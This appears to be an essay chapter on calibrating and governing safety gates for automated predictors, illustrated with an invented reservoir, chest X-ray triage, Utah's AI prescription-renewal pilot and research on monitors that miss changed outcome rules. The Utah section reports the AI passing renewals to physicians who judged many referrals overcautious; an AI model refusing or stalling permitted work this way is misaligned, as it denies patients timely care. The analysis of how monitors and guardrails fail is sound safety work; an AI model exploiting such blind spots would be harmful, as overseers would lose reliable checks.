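The company can instead start from the share of familiar cases it is willing to refuse. Conformal calibration, which Seo and colleagues used for their robot filter, turns that share into a threshold. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, give the usual rule. Sort the scores of *n* held-out familiar cases from smallest to largest and take the one in position

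*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)*α*⌉,

where *α* is the share of familiar cases to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration scores and *α* = 0.95, *k* is 950, so the threshold is the 950th smallest score. Or's robot monitor, with its 571st smallest of 600, follows the same rule.

The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that if a new familiar hour joins the 999 old ones, any of the 1,000 could equally well have been the new one. When the 1,000 scores are ranked, the new hour's score is therefore equally likely to fall in any position, and it has a 95% chance of falling in the first 950. This holds for any distribution of scores, however bad the predictor is.

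If all 8,760 hours in a year are familiar, the gate will refuse about 438 of them, and each refusal will be false unless the forecast was wrong. At 2 units each, the calls cost €43,800 a year. Accepting 99% would cut the refusals to about 88. With 999 scores, the company cannot accept 99.95%, because the rule would then select the score in position 1,000. Yu and colleagues set that score to infinity, so the gate would never refuse anything.

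The 95% is an average over the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. With one particular set of 999 scores, the yearly refusals could easily be anywhere from 320 to 560. The 95% is also an average over kinds of weather. If 200 of the familiar hours have heavy rain, the gate could refuse all 200 and still stay within its 438 refusals, although the predictor may handle those hours well.

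The calibration guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar hours. If the company replaced the OOD score with a random number between 0 and 1, the threshold would be near 0.95, and the gate would accept 95% of familiar hours, as promised, but also 95% of unfamiliar ones. Yu and colleagues state that calibration by itself guarantees neither detection nor physical safety.

Yu and colleagues also show a real score failing in this way. They trained a model on collision-free runs of a simulated vehicle steering round an obstacle. The records contained many moments close to the obstacle but little variety in the steering there, since only some movements avoid a crash. The model learned to predict nearly the same result whatever the steering. As the researchers changed the steering more and more, the average distance to the nearest training examples stayed below the 90% threshold. In some cases the disagreement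 between several models even fell, because they all had the same fault.

Their proof gives a condition for such failures, which is easy to apply to the valve with invented numbers. Suppose each extra percentage point of opening lowers tomorrow's level by 2 cm, but the predictor has learned an effect of only 0.5 cm. At a familiar setting, its forecast is off by 5 cm. At a setting *d* points away, the error is at least 1.5*d* − 5 cm, which exceeds the company's tolerance of 20 cm once *d* is above 17. Suppose also that the OOD score depends on the forecast, rises by at most 0.1 for each centimetre of predicted change, and starts 1.5 below the threshold. The score then cannot reach the threshold until *d* is 30, so every setting between 17 and 30 points away passes the gate with an unacceptable forecast. A different threshold could not restore the information that the score has lost. Yu and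 colleagues instead train the model to react more strongly to its controls, and report better detection in simulation and on a real robot.

### Calibrating by storm

Neighbouring hours are not exchangeable, because rain at three in the morning usually continues at four. A set of 999 calibration hours might therefore come from only 40 stretches of weather. If the company splits its hours at random between training and calibration, most calibration hours will have a neighbour from the same storm in the training data. They will get more familiar scores than hours from a new storm, which makes the threshold too strict, and next winter the gate will refuse far more than 5% of ordinary storm hours.

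It is better to hold out whole storms. Suppose the company sets aside 59 storms, trains the predictor on the rest, and records the highest hourly score in each held-out storm. The rule then gives position ⌈60 × 0.95⌉ = 57, so the threshold is the 57th smallest of the 59 maxima. If storms are exchangeable, a new storm of a familiar kind has at least a 95% chance of passing without any refusal. Calibrating by storm is also closer to what the engineer cares about, because twenty refusals in one storm wake her only once. The company can split dry weather into week-long blocks and calibrate on those the same way.

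Calibrating on whole storms leaves fewer examples than calibrating on hours. The company needs at least 19 storms for a 95% threshold, because with 18 the rule again sets the threshold at infinity. A threshold that lets entire familiar storms pass is usually higher than one set hour by hour, so it may catch fewer unfamiliar hours. Storms may not be exchangeable either, if the calibration storms all came from wet winters or the climate has changed since.

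### Most refusals concern ordinary weather

If 1% of hours are unfamiliar, and the gate refuses 80% of those and 5% of familiar hours, only about 14% of its refusals concern unfamiliar hours. An engineer who finds about six familiar hours for every unfamiliar one may begin to approve settings without looking, which would raise *q*.

Loosening the threshold raises that share, but the gate then misses more unfamiliar hours. The table assumes that a gate accepting 99% of familiar hours would catch only 60% of unfamiliar ones, that half of the unfamiliar hours it misses lead to a bad setting, and that the engineer never makes a mistake. It leaves out bad forecasts for familiar hours.

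| Over 10,000 hours | Accept 95% of familiar hours | Accept 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar hours refused | 495 | 99 |
| Unfamiliar hours refused | 80 | 60 |
| Share of refusals that concern unfamiliar hours | 14% | 38% |
| Unfamiliar hours accepted | 20 | 40 |
| Cost of referrals (*c* = 2) | 1,150 | 318 |
| Loss from bad settings (*L* = 100) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 2,150 | 2,318 |

The stricter threshold gives a slightly lower overall loss here, even though six in seven of its refusals seem unnecessary. The looser threshold would give the lower loss if *L* were below about 83, and weather data cannot determine whether *L* is 80 or 100.

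### Judgements that no dataset supplies

The figure of 100 counts only the company's lost water. If a bad setting also waterlogs a farmer's field and costs him 300, *L* is 400 and the limit on *p* falls from 2% to 0.5%. A surveyor can estimate the damage to the field but can't settle whether the company ought to count it. Setting the cost of a referral also requires a judgement about how long a town may reasonably wait with the water rising. And because the rule only adds up losses, it treats ten small losses to ten people the same as one loss of equal total to a single farm. The farmer who carries the remaining risk every winter may well object.

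Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

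Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Many designs for automated decisions divide the work this way. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a model that answers yes, no or "to be decided", with the thresholds stored outside it as a written policy. An organisation can then make the system more cautious without retraining the model. Chandrasekaran does not estimate costs for any application and leaves each user to choose a threshold that fits their own.

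The division is useful but incomplete, because the probability that reaches the company's managers already depends on similar judgements. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists also make such judgements when they choose methods and describe their data. In one of her cases, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many tumours there were, and the count affected how dangerous dioxin appeared. For the reservoir, someone decided that a forecast counts as wrong at 20 cm. Someone may also decide to leave out a storm because a gauge gave odd readings, and if that storm had one of the highest scores, the threshold drops and the gate refuses more often.

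Douglas also allows people to use values to decide how much evidence is enough, but not as a substitute for evidence. A manager who wants fewer night calls may therefore argue openly for a looser threshold, but he may not understate the error rate.

The judgement is harder to see when it takes the form of a weight. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a bank should automate a role. It scores four risks between 0 and 1: lost know-how, lost resilience, exposure to regulation, and damage to trust. A role fails if any score reaches 0.70. If it passes all four but their weighted average reaches 0.60, a person has to supervise the software. The weights are 0.30 for know-how, 0.25 for resilience, 0.30 for regulation and 0.15 for trust.

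Consider a role that scores 0.52 on know-how and regulation and 0.69 on resilience and trust. Its weighted average is 0.588, so the bank may automate it. With equal weights the average would be 0.605, and the role would keep a human supervisor. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say the weights came from a consensus inside Santander's AI laboratory and express a governance choice. They gave trust the lowest weight because they consider it the easiest of the four to recover. The trust score covers customers' expectations and staff morale, but because the consensus they describe was internal, neither customers nor branch staff helped decide its weight.

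### Who should choose

The developer of a predictor knows its errors best, often from many sites. But the developer does not know what a night call costs at this reservoir, and its product looks better when it refuses less often. The operator knows *c* and *q* and has to keep the service running. But it saves the cost of every call the software avoids, while other people bear part of the losses from a flood, so an operator left to set the threshold alone will tend to leave those losses out.

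A regulator can make the company count those losses and can hold every company to the same minimum. But it is slower, knows less about any one valve, and may have its own stake if it has promoted the technology.

People downstream have a claim to help set the threshold because they carry the risk and know things that affect *L*. A farmer can tell the company that a flood in April would drown his lambs, while one in November would only wet the grass. The usual objection is that they would demand no risk at all, which would send every case to the engineer and cause delays that harm some of the same people. Residents also disagree with one another, and those who come to a public meeting may not speak for the rest.

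These considerations favour splitting the choice between the regulator and the operator. The regulator should hear the people affected, then decide which losses count and how much risk outsiders may bear. The operator should then use its own figures for *c* and *q* to set a threshold at least strict enough to respect that limit. The developer should supply the error rates but not choose among them. The main weakness of this arrangement is that a regulator can easily skip the hearing.

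### Normal chest X-rays

Radiologists spend much of their time on X-rays that show nothing of note, and software could report some of these automatically. Plesner and colleagues, in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), measured how the threshold affects such reporting. They collected chest X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals. Two specialists, who did not see the software's output, judged 1,231 remarkable and 730 unremarkable. A commercial tool gave each image a probability of being remarkable, and any image below the threshold would have received an automatic normal report. The last column is an estimate from the published rates.

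| Remarkable X-rays that still reach a radiologist | Unremarkable X-rays correctly reported by software | Remarkable X-rays wrongly reported as normal |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 |

Moving from 99.0% to 98.0% adds 41 correct automatic reports and about 13 wrong ones. Roughly a quarter of the extra reports are therefore wrong, although the error rate over all automatic reports is still only about 6%. If radiologists made no mistakes on these images, the cost rule would favour the move only where a reading costs at least a quarter as much as a missed finding.

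The hospitals' own radiology reports had caught 87.2% of the remarkable images. When Plesner and colleagues set the tool to miss the same share, it made critical misses in 2.2% of remarkable images, compared with 1.1% for the hospitals' reports. A single value of *L* would have hidden this difference in harm because the two miss rates were equal. At settings that caught at least 95.4% of remarkable images, the tool made critical misses no more often than the hospitals' reports did.

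The study used old images and sent no automatic reports to patients. Its results show how much radiologist time each threshold would save and how many findings it would miss. They don't settle how many missed findings a hospital should accept to save that time, or whether its patients should have a say in that.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried to settle such questions by contract. Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, renews existing prescriptions there under a temporary waiver of state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets limits that amount to a normative gate with a fallback. The software may renew listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances,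 and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement sets how many patients physicians must review, but not how well the software must perform. It lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for any of them. It also refers to predetermined safety thresholds for passing cases to a physician, but doesn't give their values. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the software must demonstrate consistent safety before the second phase begins, but it gives no number either.

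A quota of 250 cases gives limited evidence about how often serious errors occur. If physicians found none in 250 independent cases, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below about 1.2%. If the true rate were one in 1,000, 250 cases would contain no serious error 78% of the time. The list also has about 190 drugs, so 250 patients could mean little more than one patient per drug.

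Published accounts of the quota differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be a much stronger test than 250 patients overall. Months later, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a check of every case.

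The state's medical licensing board had no part in choosing these numbers. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of 20 April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. Officials refused the next day, saying that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, a physician still reviewed every renewal, and the board's role was advisory. Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the AI specialists who oversaw the programme in July included no doctors.

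The error rate in the first five months depends heavily on how an error is defined. According to Fierce Healthcare, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. If a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it, the share of appropriate recommendations rises to 97%.

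The second figure could not be lower than the first, because the second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned and so could not reject a recommendation that the first had approved. If a state required physicians to agree with the software in 95% of cases, the software would pass by one figure and fail by the other. The agreement does not specify which figure to use. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on information that the software had gathered, so both groups could overlook a question that it had never asked. The state has since begun an independent review.

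In the remaining 28% of cases, the software passed the request to a physician, who considered this overcautious 31% of the time. Per 1,000 requests, that is about 87 unnecessary referrals, compared with about 65 renewals that the first physician questioned. Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. In a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. The two positions imply different values of *c*/*L*, and neither side has published one. The ratio is hard to estimate because, without robust evidence of benefit, nobody knows how much harm a delayed renewal does. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*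 page reported no such evidence, but also no serious safety incidents.

The contract is somewhat clearer about who bears the remaining risk. Doctronic must protect the state's offices from claims, and injured patients keep their legal remedies against the company. The state will not take action against physicians merely because the renewals carry their names. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, still finds the company's accountability for injuries unclear.

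Physicians still had to approve every renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). So the pilot had not yet tested the software acting alone, and its agreement rates come from a period when a physician could stop each mistake.

The state handled its next prescribing pilot differently. Nolla Health's software prescribes eight acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued, those for the next 400 afterwards, and at least 10% of prescriptions each month from then on. These figures come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), which also reports that the company met the licensing board before approval and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Finding no serious errors in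 the first 100 patients would only show that the serious error rate is below about 3%. The cost rule can justify accepting weaker evidence here, because a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug.

### What a threshold record contains

Individual decisions are easier to log than the choice of threshold. For each decision, Chandrasekaran's design stores the input's identifier, the model version, the predicted probabilities, the threshold in force and the final decision. A reviewer can then work out why the valve opened on a given night and what a different threshold would have done. The log doesn't include the reason for the threshold's value, so the company needs a second document for that. The entries below are invented.

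| Entry | The reservoir's OOD threshold |
|---|---|
| Score | Mean distance to the 20 nearest recorded hours, for version 3 of the predictor |
| Rule | 57th smallest of 59 storm maxima, for 95% acceptance of familiar storms |
| Calibration data | Storms from six years of records; the hydrologist left out two because a gauge had failed |
| Definition of an error | Forecast wrong by more than 20 cm |
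| Expected refusals | About one familiar storm in 20 |
| Detection of unfamiliar storms | Unknown, because the records contain none |
| Costs | *c* = 2 from the payroll, *L* = 400 from a surveyor's estimate, *q* = 0.5% from last year's referrals |
| Losses counted | The company's water and crops as far as the town bridge; fish left out |
| Who chose | The operations director, after a meeting with the river authority and eleven residents |
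| Objections | Two farmers asked for a stricter threshold from March to May; the director declined because of the extra night calls |
| Who bears the remaining loss | The company's insurer, except for crop losses below €2,000, which fall on the farmers |
| Who may change it | The operations director and the river authority together, in writing |
| Expiry | After twelve months, or at once after a fire, felling or building work upstream |

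A company will be most tempted to leave out the entries on objections and uninsured losses. A farmer who loses a crop can learn from them that somebody considered his loss, what they decided and whom to ask about it. The expiry entry matters because a threshold based on six years of storms reflects conditions in the valley during those years, and somebody has to be responsible for noticing when they have changed.

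## Changes that the gates cannot see

The company's six years of records contain 140 hours with about 8 mm of rain, soil moisture near 30% and water about 150 cm below the top of the dam. One night the readings are the same, and the software proposes opening the valve to 25%. The engineers often used that setting in such weather, so the support check passes. The OOD score is far below the threshold, and 38% of the held-out hours have higher scores. The normative gate allows any setting between 5% and 40%. The predictor forecasts that the water will rise 30 cm by the next night, which is within the safe band, so the software opens the valve to 25%.

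But a month earlier, a wildfire burnt the slopes above the reservoir. Suppose rain now runs off them so much faster that the water rises 110 cm, to 40 cm below the top. The forecast is wrong by 80 cm, four times the company's tolerance. Every gate worked as designed, but they still produced a false acceptance. Under the company's threshold record, the threshold lapses after a fire, but that rule only works if somebody tells the company about the fire.

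### Why no check on the inputs can detect a changed outcome rule

Nobody knows tomorrow's water level when the valve moves. The thesis *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) notes that a model's accuracy is very hard, and often impossible, to calculate without the true outcomes. The gates therefore have to work with the inputs, and a short proof shows how this limits them.

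Let *X* be the inputs on a randomly chosen night, *T* any score calculated from them, and *t* the threshold. Let *A* be the set of all inputs whose score exceeds *t*. Before the fire, the gate refuses a share of nights equal to

*P*(*T*(*X*) > *t*) = *P*(*X* ∈ *A*) = *α*.

The probability that *X* falls in *A* depends only on *p*(*x*), how often each kind of input occurs. If the fire changes *p*(*y*|*x*) but not *p*(*x*), this probability is still *α* after the fire. The same holds for every threshold, so the score's distribution does not change. The gate's detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

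The proof covers any score *T*, including one that uses the training data, the forecast, the predictor's internal features or the disagreement between several models, because only *X* varies from night to night once training ends. It also covers the proposed valve setting, which the software calculates from the forecasts. If the score uses random numbers, they can count as part of *X*. For a score calculated over a whole season, *X* becomes the list of all the season's inputs, and the result holds if the fire leaves the joint distribution of that list unchanged.

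A gate that refuses 5% of nights before the fire will therefore refuse 5% of them afterwards. The company could catch half of the bad nights only by refusing half of all nights. Collecting more records from before the fire would not help.

### Tests on loans and on ten datasets

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, gives the same argument briefly and tests it on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict which borrowers would default. For each later year up to 2018, four monitors compared the borrowers' features, the model's scores and its confidence with those of 2008, and measured the uncertainty of its predictions.

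In one scenario, Solozobov left the features alone and reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, rising from 3% of them in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards. The reversals did not change any monitor's reading in any year. The readings had to stay the same because the monitors do not use the outcomes. Solozobov describes the result as a structural verification, and it confirms that no outcome data had leaked into the monitors.

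Solozobov compared two scenarios that added the same random noise to three features, the second of which also reversed 2% to 20% of the outcomes. The input monitors reacted to the noise, but their readings were identical in both scenarios. So even when an input monitor raises an alarm, the size of the alarm does not show how far the outcome rule has changed.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) tests a monitor designed to react only to changes that reduce accuracy. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is trained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a table of examples with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training.

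The monitor takes a batch of 128 new rows and briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its first predictions on them. The retraining also aims to keep the model's answers correct on a small set of familiar rows with known outcomes. These goals conflict when the new batch is familiar, because similar rows need opposite answers. An unfamiliar batch causes less conflict, so the error on the familiar rows ends up lower. The monitor raises an alarm when that error falls below the 5th percentile of the errors it recorded with familiar batches.

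The monitor worked well on many real changes. Accuracy had fallen noticeably between the familiar and the new data in seven datasets, and in six of these the better of two versions of the monitor raised an alarm at least 99% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues then made two artificial changes to ten datasets. The first changed how common each outcome was, which usually changes the mix of inputs too. The second changed the outcome rule but not the inputs. The table gives the monitor's AUROC for six of the ten datasets.

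| Dataset | No change | Mix of outcomes changed | Outcome rule changed | Fall in accuracy when the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 65 points |
| Bank Marketing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 83 points |
| Covertype | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 87 points |
| Credit Default | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 67 points |
| UCI Heart | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 52 points |
| Waterbirds | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 98 points |

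When the outcome rule changed, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points across the ten datasets, but on nine of them the monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value when nothing had changed. Changing the mix of outcomes barely affected accuracy, yet the monitor detected it with an AUROC of 0.92 or more on seven datasets. On most datasets, someone relying on this monitor would have investigated a change that did little harm and missed one that severely reduced accuracy.

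Covertype is the exception, but the proof rules out a real improvement there if its inputs kept the same distribution. The 0.79 may be chance, since each figure comes from only two runs, or a side effect of how the researchers drew the batches. The baseline on UCI Heart is high because its familiar rows already differed slightly from one another before anyone changed anything.

### When the representation drops the variable that matters

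The proof assumes that the inputs contain no trace of the change, but sometimes they contain one that the predictor discards. Suppose the company installs a camera that points at the slopes, and the predictor compresses each picture into 20 numbers. Training keeps whatever helps to forecast the water level. For six years the slopes were green, so their colour did not help, and the 20 numbers may not reflect it. A picture of burnt slopes can then produce the same numbers as a picture of green ones.

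A gate that uses only a compressed description Φ(*x*) of a situation *x* and the proposed action *a* computes a function *r*(Φ(*x*), *a*). If two situations have the same description, the gate must make the same decision about the action in both. If the action is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the gate is wrong about one of them.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how much this matters in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal, and a filter checks each proposed push. If the filter rejects a push, the ball brakes. The maze contains a randomly placed block that appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed.

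The researchers gave the filter three descriptions of the scene. The first was the planner's own, which came from a model trained only to predict what happens next. The second came from a version of that model with safety labels added to its training, and the third from a separate network trained on the safety labels alone. The researchers then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other.

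| Description used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | All dangerous actions accepted | Dangers due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 0% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels | 10% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| From a separate safety network | 86% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

Given the planner's own description, the filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The block was visible in the images but missing from the description.

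Conformal calibration did not reveal the fault. Mootz and colleagues set each threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and all three filters came close to that figure. Most of the dangers involved walls, which a filter can detect from the ball's position and speed. But the filter with the planner's description accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. A gate can meet its overall guarantee and still fail on cases that depend on a variable missing from its representation, because those cases are a small part of the calibration set.

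The missing block also made the filter refuse more safe actions. To measure this, the researchers grouped similar descriptions and actions into cells and calculated the share of safe actions whose cell also contained a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded dangerous action must refuse all the safe actions in those cells. With the planner's description, 96% to 97% of the safe actions were in such cells, compared with 44% to 46% for the separate network. Real filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, which is why the refusal rates in the table are lower.

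The separate network is a promising remedy, though the evidence comes from one simulated maze and one planning model. It is harder to apply to the fire. The safety network learned to represent the block because its training data included many collisions with blocks, but the company has no records of storms on burnt slopes, so an engineer would have to write the check on the slopes' colour by hand. If no camera pointed at the slopes, no network could recover the information. Mootz and colleagues prove that every encoder gives identical descriptions to two situations with identical observations.

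### When the predictor barely responds to the action

A predictor can also fail by underestimating an action's effect, as the vehicle model of Yu and colleagues did near an obstacle. Their Proposition 1, already applied to the valve, gives the exact condition under which an OOD score fails to detect this error.

Take an action that the records support and another action at a distance *d* from it. The proposition uses these quantities:

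- *m* is the least that the true result changes for each unit of *d*.
- *L*<sub>*F*</sub> is the most that the predicted result changes for each unit of *d*, and it is smaller than *m*.
- *K* is the most that the OOD score changes for each unit of change in the predicted result.
- *ε*<sub>0</sub> is the prediction error at the supported action.
- *γ* is the distance between the score at the supported action and the threshold.
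- *E* is the largest error that the company can tolerate.
- *r* is the distance within which these limits hold.

The gate then accepts every action with

(*E* + *ε*<sub>0</sub>)/(*m* − *L*<sub>*F*</sub>) < *d* ≤ min{*r*, *γ*/(*K L*<sub>*F*</sub>)},

although the prediction error exceeds *E*.

The lower limit comes from the error. Moving away by *d* changes the true result by at least *md* and the predicted result by at most *L*<sub>*F*</sub>*d*. These changes therefore differ by at least (*m* − *L*<sub>*F*</sub>)*d*, and the original error can offset at most *ε*<sub>0</sub> of that difference. The upper limit comes from the score, which rises by at most *K L*<sub>*F*</sub>*d* and cannot cross the threshold until this bound reaches *γ*.

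Suppose *m* = 1, *L*<sub>*F*</sub> = 0.2, *K* = 1, *ε*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, *γ* = 0.5, *E* = 0.5 and *r* = 3. The lower limit is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the upper limit is the smaller of 3 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The gate therefore accepts every action more than 0.75 and at most 2.5 units away, even though the error for each exceeds 0.5. At a distance of 2, for example, the true result changes by at least 2 and the predicted result by at most 0.4. The error is at least 1.5, three times the tolerance, but the score rises by at most 0.4.

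The range shrinks as the predictor responds more strongly. If *L*<sub>*F*</sub> were 0.5, the lower limit would be 1.2 and the upper limit 1, so no action would meet the condition. This would not prove that the gate works, because the proposition describes only one case in which a gate must fail.

Yu and colleagues' remedy follows from this. During training, they select the recorded cases that lie closest to their neighbours and add a penalty,

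max(0, *g* − *s*²),

where *s* measures how strongly the model's prediction responds to small changes in the action and *g* is a target. The penalty disappears once *s*² reaches *g*, so training does not keep making the model more sensitive. They leave out sparsely covered cases because a very responsive model would magnify its errors there.

They tested filters built on the ordinary and the modified model, using three OOD scores: the distance to the nearest training examples, the disagreement between several models, and a density-based score called flow matching. In the two obstacle tests, the vehicle or robot received random commands and the filter replaced the ones it rejected.

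| Test | Measure | Ordinary model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle, nearest examples | Safe runs | 60% | 80% |
| Simulated vehicle, flow matching | Safe runs | 91% | 96% |
| Simulated vehicle, disagreement | Safe runs | 38% | 44% |
| Real robot, nearest examples | Safe runs | 24% | 38% |
| Real robot, flow matching | Safe runs | 90% | 100% |
| Real robot, disagreement | Safe runs | 15% | 75% |
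| Simulated arm pulling out a block, disagreement | Failed runs | 19.6% | 15.0% |

The modified model did better in every row, though the real robot made only 50 runs in each condition. The choice of score often mattered more than the modification. Even with the modified model, the simulated vehicle had an accident in more than half its runs when the filter relied on disagreement.

The penalty makes the model respond more, but not necessarily in the right direction or by the right amount. Yu and colleagues state that the penalty does not guarantee accurate predictions for arbitrary actions. It also does not help if the true effect changes after training. Suppose ash and mud from the burnt slopes half block the outlet, so that a 30% opening now releases half as much water. A predictor whose response was exactly right for the old outlet will overestimate the effect, and the gates will pass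 its forecast.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A cautious designer might keep several theories of the reservoir and act on the most pessimistic one that is still plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues work out the mathematics of such a guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The guardrail rejects an action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit.

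The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. Bengio and colleagues prove that, if

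*α* < *δ* × (the prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true probability of harm never exceeds this estimate, however long the guardrail runs. The data do not have to be independent, so the proof allows for storms that last several hours and for a policy that changes as the software learns.

Suppose the company has four theories and gave each a prior probability of 0.25. After six years of records, their probabilities are as follows.

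| Theory | Current probability | Chance of overtopping tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Run-off is the same all year | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| Run-off is faster in winter | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| Dry soil hardens and sheds rain | 0.08 | 3% |
| A drain on the slopes has collapsed | 0.02 | 40% |

The average chance of overtopping, weighted by the probabilities, is about 1.2%. If the company's limit is 2%, a guardrail that uses the average accepts the action. With *α* = 0.05, Bengio and colleagues' guardrail keeps the first three theories and rejects the action because of the third. With *α* = 0.01, it also keeps the fourth, and the estimate rises to 40%. The guarantee is more likely to hold with the smaller *α*, with a probability of about 96% compared with 80% for *α* = 0.05.

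None of the four theories mentions a fire, so the prior probability of the truth is zero. No positive *α* can be smaller than *δ* × 0, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guardrail will still calculate the highest chance of harm among the four theories, and the result will look as reliable as it did before.

Collecting more data would not necessarily correct this. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is not among those considered and the observations are independent, belief settles on the theories statistically closest to the truth. Closeness is averaged over all the data, and most hours at the reservoir are dry, so the closest theory could describe the dry hours almost perfectly and be badly wrong about storms.

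Their experiment does not test this situation. A player chooses among ten levers, and each pays a random amount around an average that depends on a hidden string of ten yes-or-no values. The game lasts at most 25 turns and ends early if a payment exceeds a certain limit, which counts as an explosion. The guardrail considers all 1,024 possible strings, so the true one is always among them.

Over 10,000 games for each setting, the guardrail with a very small *α* allowed few explosions but rejected almost every action, so the player earned little. With *α* close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. Each string has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with *δ* = 5% would require an *α* below about 0.00005, which is close to the values at which the guardrail rejects nearly every action.

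Even a guardrail that knew the hidden string allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% chance of harm per turn, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The company could add a theory in which a fire speeds up the run-off and give it a prior probability of 1%. The guarantee would then cover fires, but for *δ* = 5% it would require an *α* below 0.0005. This lower *α* would make the guardrail keep more of the improbable theories and refuse more nights because of them. Somebody would also have to think of fires in advance, just as somebody had to think of requiring the fire service's notice.

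### When the software's own actions change the process

Fires come from outside, but the software can also change the process by taking over from the engineers. Suppose the engineers used a 35% opening in heavy rain only after the farmer phoned to say the rain was easing, and the water then fell by 20 cm. Because the calls were not recorded, the predictor now forecasts a 20 cm fall for any 35% opening in heavy rain, whether or not the farmer has called.

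The software now uses this setting whenever the forecast favours it, whether or not the rain is easing. Suppose the rain is easing on a third of such nights, and on the others the water rises by 30 cm despite the opening. The water then rises by about 13 cm on average, and the forecast is wrong by 50 cm on two nights out of three. The gates still pass, and the river and the slopes have not changed, but the relation between the setting and the outcome has, because the people who chose the setting had information that the software lacks.

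Other people may also react to the new policy. The operators of a power station upstream might release more water whenever they see that the reservoir is low. If the software keeps the reservoir lower than the engineers did, the operators will release more, and the reservoir will rise further after the same rain. In the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues, the hospital's decisions likewise changed the outcomes its model was forecasting.

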